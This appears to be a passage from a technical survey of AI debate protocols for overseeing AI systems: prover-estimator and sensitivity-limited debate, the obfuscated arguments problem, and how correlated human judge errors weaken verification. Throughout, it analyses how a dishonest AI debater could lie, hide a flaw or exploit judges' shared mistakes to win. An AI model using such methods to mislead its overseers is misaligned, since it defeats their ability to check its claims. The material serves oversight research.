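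Errors can therefore be systematic and fall on any questions without doing harm, provided that the judge's and prover's errors together affect no more than a share ε of the questions M asks. Because this share is measured over M's own questions, it does not require a distribution of everyday questions like the one in Irving's proposal. If M is adaptive, though, the limit must hold on every run that a dishonest prover could produce, because a few early lies could steer M towards questions that the judge usually gets wrong.

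If the judge's answers varied randomly, the published checks would fail. Suppose 80 percent of raters favour the right answer to each question. An honest prover that lists the favoured answers would pass ten checks, each made by a single rater, only 11 percent of the time. The verifier could instead ask a panel of 39 raters about each checked entry. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the ten majorities is wrong is below 1 percent, and the total of 390 answers does not grow with N. Questions that divide raters evenly have no favoured answer to predict, so they would also have to fit within the allowance for mismatches.

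M's output could also vary from run to run, so the correct output would need a new definition. This is a minor problem if M is robust. If each of the 1,001 questions goes to a single rater, and each answer has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, about 20 percent of the answers will be wrong, well within the 40 percent that the vote tolerates. The share stays near 20 percent in a longer run, so random errors do not build up as they do in a chain.

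### Oracles that expose a single lie

Chen and colleagues also give an argument for computations that are not robust, but it requires the oracle to agree with a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate even at points that do not correspond to real questions. The prover encodes its questions in one polynomial and its answers in another, and commits to both. The verifier then compares them with the oracle at one random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of the points in a large field, so one question almost certainly exposes a single lie about a contract.

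Human judgement is very unlikely to meet this requirement, because a rater cannot answer a question whose bits have been replaced by numbers other than 0 and 1. The proof of IP = PSPACE cannot be used with a human judge for the same reason. In principle, someone could calculate the missing values. Suppose a rater checks a study for two flaws and rejects it if it has either. Let a = 1 if the first flaw is present and b = 1 if the second is, with each 0 otherwise. The polynomial a + b − ab is then 1 when the rater rejects the study and 0 when the rater accepts it, and someone who knew the rater's answers to all four possible questions could calculate its value at any other point. For questions 300 bits long, that would generally take 2³⁰⁰ answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a database, whose owner can do such a calculation because the entries are already there.

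Signatures are another way to handle the contract. Chiesa and colleagues and, independently, Goldwasser and Kalai consider an oracle that digitally signs each answer together with its question. The prover then shows that every answer M used carries a valid signature. This requires no robustness, no honest opponent and no oracle queries by the verifier. But the prover can no longer rely on predicting the judge's answers, because it needs a real signature for each one. A person would have to judge all 1,000 clauses before the proof could exist, and any mistaken judgements would also carry valid signatures.

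## Prover-estimator debate: uncertainty moved from the judge to the debaters

The single-prover protocols and doubly-efficient debate both need an AI system to run the whole base computation and record each step in a form that a person could check. For many true claims, that record would be too long to write. Barnes and Christiano observe in *Debate update* that experts often have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer but can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. These experts rely on concepts and instincts formed by experience, and an AI system may do the same.

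*Recursive debate* avoids the full record. Debater A splits a claim into subclaims that together support it, and the debaters select one for A to split next. This repeats until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly. With ten subclaims per split and six splits, the complete argument contains a million basic claims, but a debate follows one path through it and mentions only 60 subclaims. If A is lying, though, someone has to steer the debate towards a false subclaim.

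### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found that debaters often cannot do this, and called the difficulty the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test proves that the number is composite without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that factors exist. A dishonest A claims that there are none, and splits this claim into ten: there is no factor in the first tenth of the possible range, none in the second tenth, and so on. One of the ten subclaims is false, but B can identify it only if it knows roughly where the smaller factor lies. A splits each subclaim that B challenges in the same way, so if B guesses, it has to be right about 308 times in a row, with one chance in ten each time.

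The example assumes that nobody can factor such numbers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2048-bit keys remain secure. But a month later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The obfuscated arguments problem would remain even with a fast factoring method, because Barnes and Christiano also encountered it in human debates about physics.

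A dishonest debater in those debates could pick a subclaim that would support the answer if true, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater could then defend that subclaim in the same way. After five repetitions, the chance that all five subclaims are false is only about 3 percent, so the debater is almost certainly defending something true. The argument went wrong at an earlier step, but neither side knows which. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

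The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then raise the same objection that an honest opponent would raise against the factoring argument, that there is a flaw somewhere but they can't say where. Splitting the argument further did not always produce easy questions. In the honest arguments the team wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a basic step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

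### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol, designed with Piliouras, in which B no longer has to locate the flaw. B only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A is the *prover* and B the *estimator*. In the revised version of the protocol, they proceed like this:

1. A answers the original question yes or no, and B states a probability that the right answer is yes. The verifier draws an answer with B's probability and pays A a small reward if it matches A's answer.
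2. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. A then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. B gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The verifier draws one combination from B's probabilities and applies a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, to work out whether the current claim is true. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction A predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount is proportional to the difference.
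5. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.

After d splits, the judge rules on the last claim, and the verifier scores A's prediction against that ruling. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, and the game is zero-sum.

Step 4 checks whether B's estimates are consistent with one another. Suppose the claim that caffeine helps is true and rests on a majority vote of three studies, all of which support it. There is one split, with stakes of 4/9 for the opening reward, 2/3 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's answer. If both debaters are honest, B estimates 100 percent throughout and A earns 4/9, or about 0.44.

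Now suppose B starts by giving only a 40 percent chance that caffeine helps. The opening reward falls to 0.18 on average, which saves B 0.27. A replies that 40 percent is too low and lists the three studies. If B now tells the truth about them, the vote is yes, and A earns 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the inconsistency. If B keeps lying, its estimates must give a majority only a 40 percent chance. The smallest distortion that does this puts each study at 60 percent, with a 20 percent chance that any given pair fails together. A picks any study, the judge confirms it, and A again earns 0.4. Either way, B loses more than it saved.

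The human oracle in this protocol is deterministic, as it was in the one-question protocol. In the stochastic protocol, a report of 75 percent meant that a quarter of raters would disagree with the rest. Here, when B reports 75 percent, the number expresses B's own uncertainty about an answer that is already fixed. For example, an interval either contains a factor of RSA-2048 or doesn't, but B can still be right to give a 90 percent probability that it doesn't.

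### Estimates that A cannot beat

In the factoring example, B assigns a probability of zero to the claim that the number is prime, so A earns no opening reward. When A divides the range into ten intervals, B says that exactly one contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. Every combination drawn from these probabilities includes one false subclaim, which is consistent with B's answer of zero.

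B estimates a 90 percent chance that any given interval is empty. Suppose A picks an interval at random and says this estimate is too low. Nine times in ten the interval is empty and A gains 0.1. One time in ten it contains the factor and A loses 0.9, so A's average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. If A splits the interval into ten parts, B gives each part a 99 percent chance of being empty, and A's average gain is still zero. B still doesn't know where the factor is, but A can gain on average only by knowing more than B does.

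The general proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, with tests that query A a few times. These include the tests that determine A's rewards. The proof starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test distinguishes the estimates from the truth by at least δ, on average over the questions, the proof adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments to the order of 2^q/δ². B's final strategy consists of these adjustments, so it is not much larger than A's if q is small and δ is not too close to zero.

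Nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a modest-sized B with good enough estimates exists. The bound on B's size is also generous. It is of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

calls to A, where n is the length of a question and η is the extra reward that this B might still let A collect. With three subclaims per split, the factor q · 2^(3q) is about 1,500. With ten it is about 10 billion, and with 99 it exceeds 10⁹⁰. The designers assume that q is a small constant, so A could not list 99 studies side by side and keep this guarantee. Real strategies may need far less than the bound. In the discussion under the post, the researcher Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that a proof of small strategies for B is too weak to matter in practice.

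The proof lets B consult A, so it does not cover an A with private knowledge. Suppose A made the composite number by multiplying two primes. A knows which intervals are empty, picks one every time, and correctly says that 90 percent is too low. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that A and B should be the same model or similar ones, and that B should be able to see A's reasoning or context. If A is much stronger than B, it may find arguments that B can't answer.

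### A leader and a follower

The protocol's main theorem has two halves. If A tells the truth, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable argument, A earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever B does. The number ρ measures how unstable the argument is, and in the caffeine example it is 1.5. For any strategy of A, honest or not, there is a B of the size given above that limits A's average reward to

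(share of questions A answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A therefore earns the most by answering as many questions correctly as it can.

The second half allows B to choose its strategy after A's is fixed. This makes the debate a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that a follower will pick the best reply to it. B has no single honest strategy that works against every A, because the estimates that defeat one dishonest A may be useless against another. The recommended training schedule therefore gives B several updates for every update to A, so that A always learns from games against a B that has adapted to A's current strategy.

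The conditions for a good result are strict. If ρ = 4 and d = 4, A earns a reward of 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024, for answering honestly. To guarantee that A then answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly, A must have stable arguments and know all the subclaims on all but about 1 in 100,000 questions, and training must bring A's average reward within about 0.00001 of the best it could achieve.

The guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, so A may still win some of them by lying. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces both features with stronger ones, in a protocol where honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question. The average is still useful in practice because, if A's reward stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1) after training, developers know that either training has failed or A has no suitable arguments for many of the questions.

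### What stability requires

Suppose the claim about caffeine needed all three studies to be right, with the same stakes as before. B again says 40 percent. It can now give each study an 80 percent chance of being right by saying there is a 20 percent chance that only the first fails, and the same chance for the second and the third. That leaves a 40 percent chance that all three are right, so B is consistent. When the judge confirms a study, B is off by only 0.2 and loses that amount. The lie saved it 0.27, so lying is profitable, and an honest A ends up with less than 0.44.

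*Stability* rules out arguments like this one. In the version of June 2025, B gives each subclaim a probability that can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims. Write pᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) for the true probability that subclaim i holds given those answers. An argument is *(ε, ρ)-stable* at a claim if

|P_q[the claim comes out true] − P_p[the claim comes out true]| < ρε

for all estimates q that differ from p by less than ε on every subclaim, whatever the earlier answers are. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate this with an estimator that believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability and should then believe the main claim with, say, 95 percent. That corresponds to ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2.

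A majority vote of three true subclaims meets this standard. If each subclaim independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time, and the error of 2.8 percentage points is within the limit of 5. If the claim needs all three, it is right only 0.9³ = 72.9 percent of the time, and the error of 27.1 points exceeds the limit.

The revised definition drops ε as a parameter and limits only the overall error in each subclaim. An argument is *ρ-stable* at a claim if, for every ε, estimates that are wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε are wrong about the claim with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The majority vote of three subclaims now has ρ = 1.5. If errors occur in exactly two subclaims at a time, and each pair has a 5 percent chance of failing, each subclaim is wrong 10 percent of the time and the majority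 is wrong 15 percent of the time. If the claim requires all three subclaims, ρ is 3.

The size of the majority matters more than the number of studies. If 66 of 99 studies support caffeine, 17 of them have to change to overturn the verdict. Changing 17 of the 66 at random always overturns it but changes each supporting study with a probability of only 17/66, so ρ is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 support caffeine, changing any one of them is enough. One chosen at random is a given study with probability 1/50, so ρ is 50.

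These differences grow with depth. The table shows the error in the main claim when the estimates are off by 10 percent on every basic claim and every split has three true subclaims.

| Number of splits | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, worst correlation | All three needed, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 15% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 22.5% | 61% |
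| 3 | 0.0016% | 34% | 94% |

Under the first version's definition, errors shrink at every split if ρ is below 1. Under the revised definition, ρ can't be below 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims, because all the subclaims might fail together. Errors can then grow by a factor of up to ρ^d. At ρ = 4 and d = 4, an error of 0.1 percentage points on each basic claim could become a 26-point error at the top.

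The same factor affects a judge who sometimes answers wrongly, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The judge's answer counts at full weight, while the total reward for honesty is only 1/ρ^(d+1). At those values, a one-in-a-thousand error that B fails to anticipate could be worth as much to A as an honest answer. If B does anticipate it, B has to allow for errors of that size in every basic claim, which brings back the 26 points.

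Despite this growth, the revised version is easier to train. In the first version, the stakes had to rise by a factor of at least 1/ε each round, which is tenfold at ε = 0.1. In the revised version they rise by a factor of ρ, which is 1.5 for the vote of three, so an honest debater's reward stays detectable for many more rounds. Choosing subclaims at random would catch a single lie about once in q^d debates, whereas the designers estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates.

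Stability resembles the Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, since both exclude arguments in which tiny errors decide the outcome, such as the contract that needs every clause approved. The Lipschitz condition applies to the judge's answer probabilities over the whole computation, while stability applies to the debaters' estimates at each split. The stochastic protocol needs the Lipschitz condition both to let true claims win and to stop false ones. In prover-estimator debate, only an honest A needs stability, because a dishonest A cannot profit from an unstable argument against a good enough B.

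For this reason Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Barnes replied in the comments that the protocol leaves her original examples unsolved. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, which a protocol that gives up on both does not do. An honest proof that needs every step is unstable, so A may have no way to win with it. Barnes would like a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. For example, mathematicians can check a lemma in the proof of a primality test but can't say which interval contains a factor.

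The designers suggest handling such claims separately, by requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would help with RSA-2048, but many legal and engineering arguments depend on every step being correct and have no formal proof.

### Stability from independent evidence

The first version of the protocol included a method for making unstable arguments stable. It follows John von Neumann's technique for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which repeats each operation several times and takes a majority vote. In a debate, A would support each subclaim with several separate pieces of evidence and count it as true if most of them hold up.

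The claim that needs three subclaims could instead have five pieces of evidence for each subclaim, with each piece right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, three or more of the five are wrong about 0.86 percent of the time. All three majorities are then right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent before, so the new argument meets the standard of ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2. With only three pieces of evidence per subclaim, the error would be about 8 points and the argument would not meet the standard.

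Deep arguments need a great deal of evidence because the votes at every level must use separate evidence. With five votes per subclaim, an argument with three levels requires 125 independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim in the original argument, and one with six levels requires 15,625. A review of a large literature might find 125 relevant studies, but a contract clause is unlikely to have even five independent sources of evidence about its meaning.

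Showing that trials are independent is much harder than showing that there are many of them. Suppose five trials of caffeine each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, which includes a 4 percent chance that all five used the same faulty exam to measure learning. The majority is then wrong 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.86 percent if the errors were independent, and adding more trials with the same exam cannot bring this below 4 percent. A debate that follows one path examines only one of the five trials, which is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the errors are shared.

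Shared errors can make a false claim win even when both debaters play honestly. Once A replaces a subclaim with a vote, the debate rewards A for reporting the vote's result. If the faulty exam made all five trials wrong, the vote supports the false subclaim, the judge finds each trial convincing, and an honest B has no reason to object. The soundness theorem still holds, but it now guarantees only that the debate reports the vote correctly, and the vote no longer matches the truth about caffeine. Stability alone affects only whether honest arguments can win, but obtaining it by voting makes safety depend on the trials' errors being independent.

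The protocol does not test for independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the pieces are independent. They also don't know whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions.

The judge can be the common cause. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. A chooses and words the subclaims, so it could force B to contradict either the judge or B's own earlier estimates. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem, because such a bias can make the result of the base computation unsafe even when the computation is run in full.

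## Sensitivity-limited debate and a noisy final judgement

In prover-estimator debate, B must assign a probability to every combination of subclaims, and the best probabilities depend on how A plays. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) removes the need for these estimates. A gives a definite answer to every subclaim, and B picks one at random to examine, using odds that B calculates from the argument's structure without knowing which answers are false. In exchange, A may not use an argument whose conclusion hinges on too few subclaims.

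### Fractional block sensitivity

In the earlier example of a majority vote of 99 studies on caffeine, A might say yes to 66 of them. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those yeses are lies, so B can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 percent, of finding a lie. If A says yes to only 50, a single lie may be enough, and B's chance could be as low as 2 percent.

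*Fractional block sensitivity* captures this difference for any rule f that turns answers to subclaims into a verdict. Let z be the answers A has given. A set S of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all the answers in S, and no others, changes the verdict. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 yeses form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block a weight w_S of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

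fbs_z(f) = max Σ_S w_S, subject to Σ_{S∋i} w_S ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, and it has a dual program with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights tᵢ of zero or more on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

fbs_z(f) = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈S} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block S.

For the vote of 99 studies, one primal solution puts equal weight on every set of 17 yeses, scaled so that the total weight on each of the 66 yes studies reaches its limit of 1. Each unit of block weight uses 17 of the 66 units available, so the total block weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the dual, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 yeses gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1 and also adds up to 66/17. Because the two totals agree, both solutions are optimal. As the number of studies grows, with two thirds saying yes and one sixth needing to change, the value approaches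 (2/3)/(1/6) = 4.

If the rule requires all n subclaims to be true and A says yes to each, every subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each block can have weight 1, so the value is n, or 1,000 for the contract with 1,000 clauses.

The value also depends on which side A defends. If A says the contract is defective and names three bad clauses, the verdict changes only if all three are fine. There is then only one sensitive block, so the value is 1. B can check any of the three clauses, because if the contract is sound, A has lied about all of them.

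The concept comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines it alongside two simpler measures. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap, which is 3 for the vote of 99. Certificate complexity is the number of answers one must confirm to be sure of the verdict, which is 50. The fractional value lies between them. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) equates it with a certificate complexity for checkers who choose at random, which is why B can expect to find a lie within about four checks.

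### The protocol

The parties agree in advance on the rule for combining subclaims, the number of splits d and a sensitivity limit ρ. A answers the original question, and each round then goes as follows:

1. A splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one yes or no. If the rule does not turn these answers into the answer A gave for the current claim, A loses.
2. B computes the fractional block sensitivity at A's answers. If it is above ρ, A loses.
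3. B draws one subclaim, choosing subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σⱼ tⱼ. It becomes the current claim, and A has to defend the answer it gave.

After d splits, the human judge answers the remaining question. A wins if the judge agrees with A's answer, and B wins otherwise.

The linear programs also settle disputes about step 2. Block weights that obey the constraints and total more than ρ prove that the argument is too sensitive, and subclaim weights that total at most ρ prove that it is not.

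An honest A wins, whatever B does, if it can find splits within the limit and answer every subclaim correctly. It needs only d splits and q answers per split, so it never writes out the full tree of subclaims.

### How often a lie surfaces

Now suppose that the current claim is false and A's split passes both checks. Let S be the set of subclaims that A has answered wrongly. S can't be empty, because correct answers would lead to the correct verdict. Reversing the answers in S makes them all correct and therefore changes the verdict, so S is a sensitive block. The weights on S add up to at least 1, and the weights on all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. The probability that B draws a subclaim in S is therefore

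Σ_{i∈S} tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ ≥ 1/ρ.

If B does, A defends a false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d splits, the probability that A has already lost or is still defending a false answer is at least ρ^(−d). The judge then rules against any false answer that remains.

At ρ = 4 and d = 5, a single debate may expose a false claim only once in 1,024 times. But an honest A never loses, so one loss in any number of debates proves that the claim is false. The chance that a false claim survives m debates is at most

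(1 − ρ^(−d))^m ≤ exp(−m/ρ^d).

About ρ^d log n debates are enough to make this chance small, where n is the length of the question. At ρ = 4 and d = 5, 4,714 debates reduce it to 1 percent. Each debate uses one human answer, whereas a full tree with 99 subclaims per split has about 9.5 billion basic questions.

### What B no longer has to know

The new protocol works for the same arguments as the one from 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ. The reason is that the subclaims B's estimates get wrong form a random block, and stability allows each subclaim to be in this block with probability at most ε. The chance of a wrong verdict is the total probability of the sensitive blocks. Dividing every probability by ε gives the constraints and objective of the first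 linear program, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ε times the fractional block sensitivity.

However, the guarantees are stronger. B now uses the same strategy against every A, and the bound of ρ^(−d) holds for each question separately, not just on average, which matters when a single answer has serious consequences.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, the best choice whatever the opponent does. For B, this is only approximately true. In a single debate, a B that knew where the lie was would do better to go straight to it than to draw at random. But over thousands of debates, the honest strategy wins almost every time, so B has little to gain by departing from it. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but they did not run training experiments.

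The new B may also need much less computation. The 2025 guarantee is of no practical use for a split into 99 studies, but for a majority vote of that size the new B needs only the weights already given. A complicated rule can still need a lot of computation, because the dual program has a constraint for every sensitive block and there can be almost 2^q of them.

Sensitivity-limited debate still fails for honest arguments that need every step. The false argument that RSA-2048 has no factors has a sensitivity of 10 at every split, so a limit of 4 excludes it, but that limit also excludes the same argument about a number that really is prime. A limit of 10 would admit both arguments, and the guaranteed chance of exposing the false one over 308 splits would be 10^(−308).

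### Why ρ^d is close to the minimum

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such a tree if human judgement is a black box. They treat an honest B and the judge as a single *checker* that sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with A, and chooses each question to the oracle based on earlier answers. Suppose the main claim is true and every split has sensitivity at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks at most m questions, there is another oracle under which the claim is false but the checker's chance of accepting it changes by at most m/ρ^d.

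The proof finds a set of answers that the checker is unlikely to examine. With a single split, a sensitive block is drawn at random, with probability proportional to its weight in the first linear program. The total weight is at least ρ, and the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1, so the drawn block contains a given subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. On average, at most m/ρ of the checker's questions fall inside the drawn block, so at least one block meets this bound. Reversing the oracle's answers in that block changes the verdict, and the checker can detect the reversal only by asking about a subclaim in the block.

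In a deeper tree, the proof uses such a block at the top, another inside each of its subclaims, and so on down to the basic questions. Each level reduces the checker's chance of asking a relevant question by another factor of ρ. To be right at least 90 percent of the time under either oracle, the checker needs at least 0.8ρ^d questions, which is 820 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. The protocol reaches the same reliability with 2,357 debates.

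The two bounds match in this way only if all the splits are about equally sensitive, and the lower bound assumes that the basic questions are all different. The lower bound counts both B's questions and the judge's, so it applies to the total work and not just the human effort. The one-question protocol from doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer for the same tree, but its debaters would have to work through all q^d basic questions. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use B's ability to solve the same problems as A, or rely on some assumption weaker than full knowledge of how the judge decides.

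### Corrupted answers and sensitivity

The robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for a single prover is a special case of low sensitivity. If a computation with N answers keeps its output when any share ε of them is wrong, every sensitive block contains more than εN answers. Giving each answer a weight of 1/(εN) then gives every sensitive block a total weight above 1, and all the weights add up to 1/ε. The sensitivity is therefore of order 1/ε, as Li and colleagues remark in a footnote.

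In the vote of 99 studies, no set of 16 changes can overturn the result, so ε is 16/99 and the bound is 6.2. The actual value of 3.9 is lower because B can ignore the 33 studies that A has already conceded, whereas uniform spot checks fall on them a third of the time. Low sensitivity does not imply robustness. If A names one bad clause in a contract, the sensitivity is 1, but a single corrupted answer reverses the verdict.

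### When the last answer may be wrong

The protocol treats one ruling against A as proof of a lie, which is safe only because the judge in this model never errs. Suppose instead that the judge's final answer is wrong with probability η, independently in each debate. An honest A always ends up defending a true answer, so it loses with probability η. Let P be the probability that a dishonest A ends up defending a false one. If it passes all the earlier checks, it loses with probability

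P(1 − η) + (1 − P)η = η + (1 − 2η)P ≥ η + (1 − 2η)ρ^(−d),

provided η is below one half. Failing an earlier check would only make A lose more often.

At ρ = 4, d = 5 and η = 5 percent, an honest A loses 5.0 percent of debates, and a dishonest A may lose only about 5.1 percent. A single loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether A is honest. An honest A has a 99 percent chance of losing at least one of its first 90 debates.

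The verifier could count losses instead, but would need about 1.3 million debates to tell these two rates apart with a 1 percent chance of error either way. A lemma in a paper on quantum states, *Optimal testing of fermionic and bosonic Gaussian states* (2026), explains the jump from a few thousand. The number of trials needed to distinguish probabilities p₁ and p₂ is of order 1/(√p₂ − √p₁)². With a perfect judge, p₁ is zero, so this reduces to 1/p₂, which is of order ρ^d. If the judge has a fixed error rate, the difference between the square roots shrinks in proportion to ρ^(−d), so the number of debates grows as ρ^(2d). According to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), no other test can improve on this kind of bound by more than a constant factor.

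Counting losses also requires the verifier to know η almost exactly. If the judge errs 5.1 percent of the time but the verifier assumes 5.0 percent, the verifier will mistake an honest A for a dishonest one.

### Asking the final question again

Independent errors are much easier to remove in the final judgement itself, by taking a majority vote of several raters. If 15 raters answer the final question and each is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 5.5 million times. Over 4,714 debates, an honest A then has less than a 0.1 percent chance of losing even once, so a single loss is again strong evidence that A lied.

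The table gives the resources needed at ρ = 4 to keep the chance of missing a false claim and the chance of ruling against an honest A to about 1 percent each.

| Splits | Chance of exposing a false claim in one debate | Debates with a perfect judge | Debates with one rater who errs 5 percent of the time | Raters per debate that make one loss decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17 | About 50 | 7 |
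| 3 | 1.6% | 293 | About 5,900 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4,714 | 1.3 million | 13 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 4.8 million | 1.4 trillion | 21 |

Going from five splits to ten adds only eight raters per debate, because the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of raters. The number of debates rises about a thousandfold, but it would rise as much with a perfect judge.

Even these panels are larger than necessary on average. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a model in which every answer flips independently with a fixed probability. Asking each of R questions on the order of log R times always removes the noise, but some tasks need only a constant factor more questions than they would without noise. One is checking whether any answer in a long list is yes, which is much like checking whether A ever loses.

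In the debate, the verifier can start with one rater and call in 14 more only if that rater rules against A. A loses if a majority of all 15 rule against it. This procedure misses about 5 percent of the lies that reach the judge, so the number of debates rises to about 4,960. Most debates end after one answer, and the average is 1.7 answers per debate. The total is about 8,400 human answers, compared with 4,714 for a perfect judge and 71,000 if every debate used 15 raters.

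### Errors that come back every time

Repeating the question does not remove a mistake that most raters share, such as overlooking the dropouts in the caffeine trial. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 guarantees that a larger majority is more reliable, but only if the voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence, concepts and methods.

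One such mistake can defeat an honest A, because a dishonest B can choose which subclaims to pursue instead of drawing them at random. If A says yes to 66 of 99 subclaims at every split, B can lead the debate to any of 1.25 billion basic questions that A has answered yes. If B knows one that people always misjudge, it can lead every debate there and win. Evaluating the whole tree would still give the right verdict, since one wrong answer can't overturn any of the votes.

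An honest A that also knows about the mistake can avoid this trap by answering the question as the judge will and giving up that study. If people wrongly reject three of the 66 good studies, A can still claim 63, and the sensitivity rises from 3.9 to 63/14, or 4.5. A slightly higher limit at the last split would allow for this. But if one misunderstanding leads them to reject 17 of the 66, the judge no longer sees a majority for the honest argument.

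Systematic errors also help a dishonest A, and they help more in deeper debates. To defend a false claim with a vote of this kind, A has to lie about 17 of the 99 subclaims at each split. With one split, the judge would have to misjudge 17 percent of the basic questions for A to escape. With five splits, the judge would have to misjudge only 17⁵ of them, about 1.4 million out of 9.5 billion, or 0.015 percent. If people get exactly those questions wrong, the judge will confirm every lie that B finds. A also chooses the splits, so it can look for questions that people get wrong, which is the danger Irving saw in measuring human error on everyday questions.

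If raters' errors are independent, each extra split therefore requires one or two more raters on the final question. Adding raters does not remove errors they share. If every rater is wrong on the same 1 percent of final questions, no panel can have an error rate below 1 percent. At ρ = 4, the guaranteed chance of exposing a lie falls below 1 percent at the fourth split. From then on, an honest A can lose more often through the judge's mistakes than a dishonest A loses through its lies.

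## Do human judges err like independent coin flips?

Adding judges to a final question helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose judges are right 80 percent of the time on average. It could be that four in five judges favour the right answer to every question, so a panel of 23 is almost always right. Or all judges could be right about the same 80 percent of questions and wrong about the rest, so a panel is no better than one person. Most debate experiments report average accuracy, which is the same in both cases.

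The judge's task in most experiments is also probably harder than in the proofs, because the judge reads a whole exchange and picks a side instead of answering one narrow question. The error rates from the experiments therefore do not apply directly to the models, although the way errors cluster may.

### How correlation limits a panel

Let n raters answer the same question, each saying yes with probability p, and let c be the correlation between any two of their answers. The variance of the share who say yes is

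p(1 − p) · [1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c].

The part of the variance that depends on 1/n shrinks as more raters join, but the rest does not, so the standard deviation cannot fall below about √(c · p(1 − p)). At c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this minimum is 0.16, whether the panel has a thousand members or 20 million.

The proof of Theorem 6.2 allows the verifier's sample to be off by 0.083 percentage points at K = 1, and 16 points is about 190 times that. For the sample to be that accurate 98 percent of the time, c would have to be below about one in two million. The version with perfect debaters, which uses 920 answers and allows an error of five points, needs c below about one in 500.

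Correlated errors also make majority votes less reliable. If 15 raters each err 5 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about once in 5.5 million questions. A standard model for correlated votes lets the error rate vary between questions according to a beta distribution. With the same average error rate and c = 0.1, the majority is wrong about once in 360 questions. Over the 4,714 sensitivity-limited debates needed at five splits, an honest debater would lose about 13 times, so a single loss would no longer prove that a debater had lied.

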